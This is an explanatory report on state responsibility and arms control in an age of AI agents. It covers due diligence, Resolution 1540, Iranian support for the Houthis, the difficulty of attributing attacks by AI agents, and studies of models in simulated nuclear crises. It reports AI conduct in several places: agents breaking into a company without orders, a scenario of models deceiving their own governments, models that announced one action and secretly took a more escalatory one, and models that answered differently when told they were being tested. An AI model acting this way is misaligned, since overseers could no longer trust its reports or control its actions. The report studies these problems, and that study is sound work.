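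### The duty to stop what a state knows about

In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines off Albania, in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. The court applied the rule that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights.

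This duty is part of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Proving a breach does not require showing that the state ordered anything. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had breached its duty to use its influence over the Bosnian Serbs to try to prevent it. The court awarded Bosnia no compensation because it could not establish that Serbian pressure would have stopped the killing.

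Governments have adopted a similar rule as a voluntary norm. They have agreed not to knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines what negotiators on military AI could learn from the cyber norms.

If a neighbour reports that hackers are running AI agents in a country's data centre, due diligence could require that country's government to investigate. It could not reasonably require the government to check every laptop. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, because a government can avoid looking and then claim it didn't know. That claim would be harder to believe if the law required cloud companies to identify their large customers.

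### From Aum Shinrikyo to Resolution 1540

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sect had bought chemicals through front companies and built its own factory. Japan belonged to the Geneva Protocol and had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but these agreements restrained the government, and no law specifically prohibited a private group from making sarin. Parliament outlawed this within weeks, and Japan ratified the convention that September.

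The convention had already addressed this problem by requiring each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the convention forbids governments to do. The Tokyo attack showed why that clause mattered, but the clause applied only to chemical weapons and only to countries that had joined.

The Security Council filled much of the gap after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. On 28 April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. States must not help non-state actors get them, must outlaw private attempts to make or acquire them, and must secure the relevant materials and control exports. In a British statement to the Council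 in March 2026, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, MacNaughtan called it the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind.

More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have reported on their laws at least once. This shows wide acceptance, but a government can pass a law without training anyone to enforce it, and the resolution sets no penalty for failing to comply. According to the United Nations, delegates at a 2025 Council meeting called for an end to the political deadlock that had delayed the work programme of the committee monitoring the resolution and the appointment of experts to its vacant posts. That year the committee produced its first technical guide to national export controls, which is voluntary.

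Resolution 1540 also relies on governments being able to enforce their laws. Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016, in areas that neither government controlled. The resolution is much better suited to a sect like Aum Shinrikyo, whose factory was in territory the Japanese government controlled, than to an armed group that rules a province.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

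Resolution 1540 already applies to some AI weapons. Its definition of means of delivery includes unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it should cover a drone built to spray nerve agent, whatever software steers it. The definition is much less likely to cover an AI model that helped someone make the nerve agent. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that AI as such falls outside the resolution, partly because states have never treated it as included.

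Nicolini describes two ways to fill the gap. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 to include AI-enabled weapons and require national laws on them. This would build on duties governments already understand, but might stretch the resolution beyond its purpose. Or the Council could pass a new resolution on emerging technologies, which would require states to control access to cloud computing for AI training and would create international oversight of private developers. Nicolini expects that negotiating this could take years.

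Under either version, governments could not outlaw capable AI models the way they could outlaw private sarin, because hundreds of millions of people use the models at work, while almost nobody has a good reason to own sarin. An AI resolution would probably have to be narrower than the original. It might require each state to punish anyone who uses AI to pursue the weapons that Resolution 1540 covers, and to make developers test whether a model can help with this before they release it.

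Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto even this. The UAE has asked the Council to stay ahead of the risk that non-state actors will use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to a statement from its UN mission. But in the Council's September 2025 debate on AI, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. For 2026, the General Assembly agreed only to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

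### Iran and the Houthis

Iran's support for the Houthis is a good test of whether governments can hold a sponsor to account, because the physical evidence is unusually strong. The Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in April 2015. In 2017 the Houthis fired ballistic missiles deep into Saudi Arabia, and UN experts examined the debris.

The experts reported in January 2018 that the missiles' dimensions and internal design matched those of Iran's Qiam-1 missile. One of the Houthis' attack drones was almost identical to an Iranian model. The experts concluded that Iran had broken the embargo by failing to take the necessary measures to prevent the supply. This was close to a due diligence finding, so they did not have to prove which Iranian official had sent the weapons.

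Iran denied supplying them. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft resolution that would have expressed concern about the experts' finding, and the Council renewed its Yemen sanctions without blaming Iran.

Saudi Arabia then tried bargaining. When it restored relations with Iran in March 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had agreed to stop arming the Houthis. But in January 2024 the US Navy seized Iranian-made missile parts from a boat off Somalia, and that autumn the UN experts said that training and equipment from Iran and its allies had turned the Houthis from a local armed group into a powerful military organisation. In July 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted about 750 tons of weapons that American commanders described as Iranian, though Iran denied any connection.

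By March 2025 the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea. That month Donald Trump said he would treat every shot they fired as a shot from Iran's weapons and leadership. This went further than either court's test, since it would make Iran responsible even for attacks it knew nothing about. Trump's response was narrower than his threat. American forces bombed the Houthis for seven weeks, and in May Oman brokered a truce between the Houthis and the United States, to which Iran was not a party.

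A proxy can also claim an attack that its sponsor may have carried out. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil plant at Abqaiq. The Houthis claimed the attack, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. The UN experts found it unlikely that the Houthis were responsible, because the weapons could not have reached Abqaiq from Houthi territory.

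| Way to hold Iran responsible | What an accuser has to show | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Iran directed the particular attack | Weak for most attacks |
| Overall control | Iran equipped the Houthis and helped to plan their campaign | Disputed; American officials said the Houthis seized Yemen's capital in 2014 against Iran's advice |
| Breaking the embargo | Iran supplied weapons, or failed to prevent their supply | Strong |

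By 2018, the evidence in this case met the least demanding of these standards. Iran kept denying the violation and faced few additional consequences for it, because Russia protected it in the Council and it was already under heavy sanctions. Better proof would probably not have changed much. Rules that hold states responsible for proxies work only if governments are willing to act on the evidence, which depends more on alliances than on law.

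### Tracing an attack by AI agents

Cyberattacks are harder to trace than attacks with physical weapons, which can leave wreckage with a manufacturer's markings. Security Council Report explains that attackers hide their location by routing traffic through other people's machines, and some plant false clues to incriminate someone else. The evidence is often spread over several countries. Even when investigators find the computer that launched an attack, they may not learn who ordered it. To accuse another state, a government must then show how that state was linked to the attack, such as by funding or tolerating the attackers. Many governments require strong proof before making a public accusation, because a mistake could cause a diplomatic or military crisis.

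The skill behind an attack is also a weaker sign of government involvement now that criminals use AI agents. Suppose governments carry out nine of every ten complex intrusions. A victim with no other evidence would be right to suspect a government. If AI agents then let criminals carry out nine times as many complex intrusions, while the number carried out by governments stays the same, governments would be behind only half of them.

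Agents can also create evidence, such as the records behind Anthropic's reports of hacking with Claude. Attackers can avoid leaving such records with a company by running an open-weight model themselves. Even when the records exist, an accused government may not believe a private company's evidence.

Investigators may also trace an attack to the right country but misunderstand why it happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. If a defence ministry's AI agents broke into a rival country's power company without orders, the victim could prove where the attack came from and reasonably conclude that the ministry had ordered it. The ministry's denial would be true, but the victim would struggle to distinguish it from the false denials that governments have made about their hackers.

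### Whether a government controls its own agents

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, describes agents as a shift from a supportive tool to an "active executor" that can choose courses of action for its user. In November, UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) examined what agents can do, the risks they pose to peace and security, and ways to govern them. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks because nobody can yet be fully sure how agents will behave.

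The law is fairly clear that a state answers for its own soldiers, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in 2001. No international court has ruled on AI agents, but the simplest reading is that an agent working for an army is part of its equipment, so the state answers for what the agent does. A government should not be able to escape blame by saying that the software acted alone.

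But blame comes after the damage, and arms control depends on predicting what the other side will do. Fujimoto and Benz imagine two countries that sign an agreement and then each use their own AI model to help make decisions. If a model deceived its own government, or attacked against orders, neither country could detect this in advance. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no agreement could realistically be enforced under those conditions.

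That conclusion is too strong for agreements about objects, because a government can dismantle a missile and inspectors can confirm that it is gone, regardless of what software the president consults. The argument is much more convincing for promises about conduct, such as not attacking a rival's satellites, if AI agents have the access needed to break those promises.

Disobedience can also be valuable. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm instead of following procedure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an automated system would leave room for this kind of disobedience. They suggest that each country may benefit if its enemies keep humans in charge, even if it doesn't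 trust those humans.

Many governments seem to accept this for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use these weapons. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would extend the idea to other military decisions. However, a person can make the final decision and still depend on a model to list the options and assess what the enemy will do next.

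### What models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

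The models readily used nuclear weapons. Claude used them at least on the battlefield in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

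Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced a little under three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. While the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once the conflict turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. This is the danger in building trust through small steps, since an opponent that had learned to trust Claude in minor disputes would have been misled when the stakes rose.

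GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns before launching a large nuclear attack near the end. This fits the theory that parties cooperate less when they expect their dealings to end soon. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadlines.

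Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose from a fixed list of actions. They varied the country and the wording and repeated each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

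The two studies' results differ partly because they count differently. Payne reports the share of whole games in which a model used a nuclear weapon, and games averaged about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over 16 turns. Payne's rates were two to three times that, so the set-up must matter as well. Payne's models had rivals, memories of earlier betrayals and a contest to win, while those in the other study answered isolated questions. Neither set-up is much like advising a real government, which can ask for more information or call an ally.

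The more worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The answers also varied by country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

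On the study's arms control questions, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate with agreements in about 70 percent of answers, while ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half. These figures probably overstate the models' opposition to agreements, because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and in all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, as most real negotiators would.

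Testing each other's models before relying on an agreement may not settle governments' doubts, because models can respond differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 mostly newer models rated their willingness to start a war in 32 scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the time, the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for all 20 models.

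The sentence also changed which factor influenced the ratings most. Without it, that factor was the chance of winning for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, the number of civilian victims came first for 12. Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception, and a real inspector would not announce a test so bluntly. But models can sometimes recognise a test without being told. An inspector who found a model peaceful would then have learned how it behaves under inspection. That is much less useful than the same knowledge about a missile, because a model may behave differently when it is not being inspected.

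Governments can make firmer promises about which systems their AI agents can access than about how those agents will behave. A government can promise that no AI agent is connected to a missile's launch controls without having to predict what an agent would do, and it would know whether the promise was true. The promise would still be hard to verify, because inspectors would need access to some of the country's most secret systems and an engineer could add the connection later.
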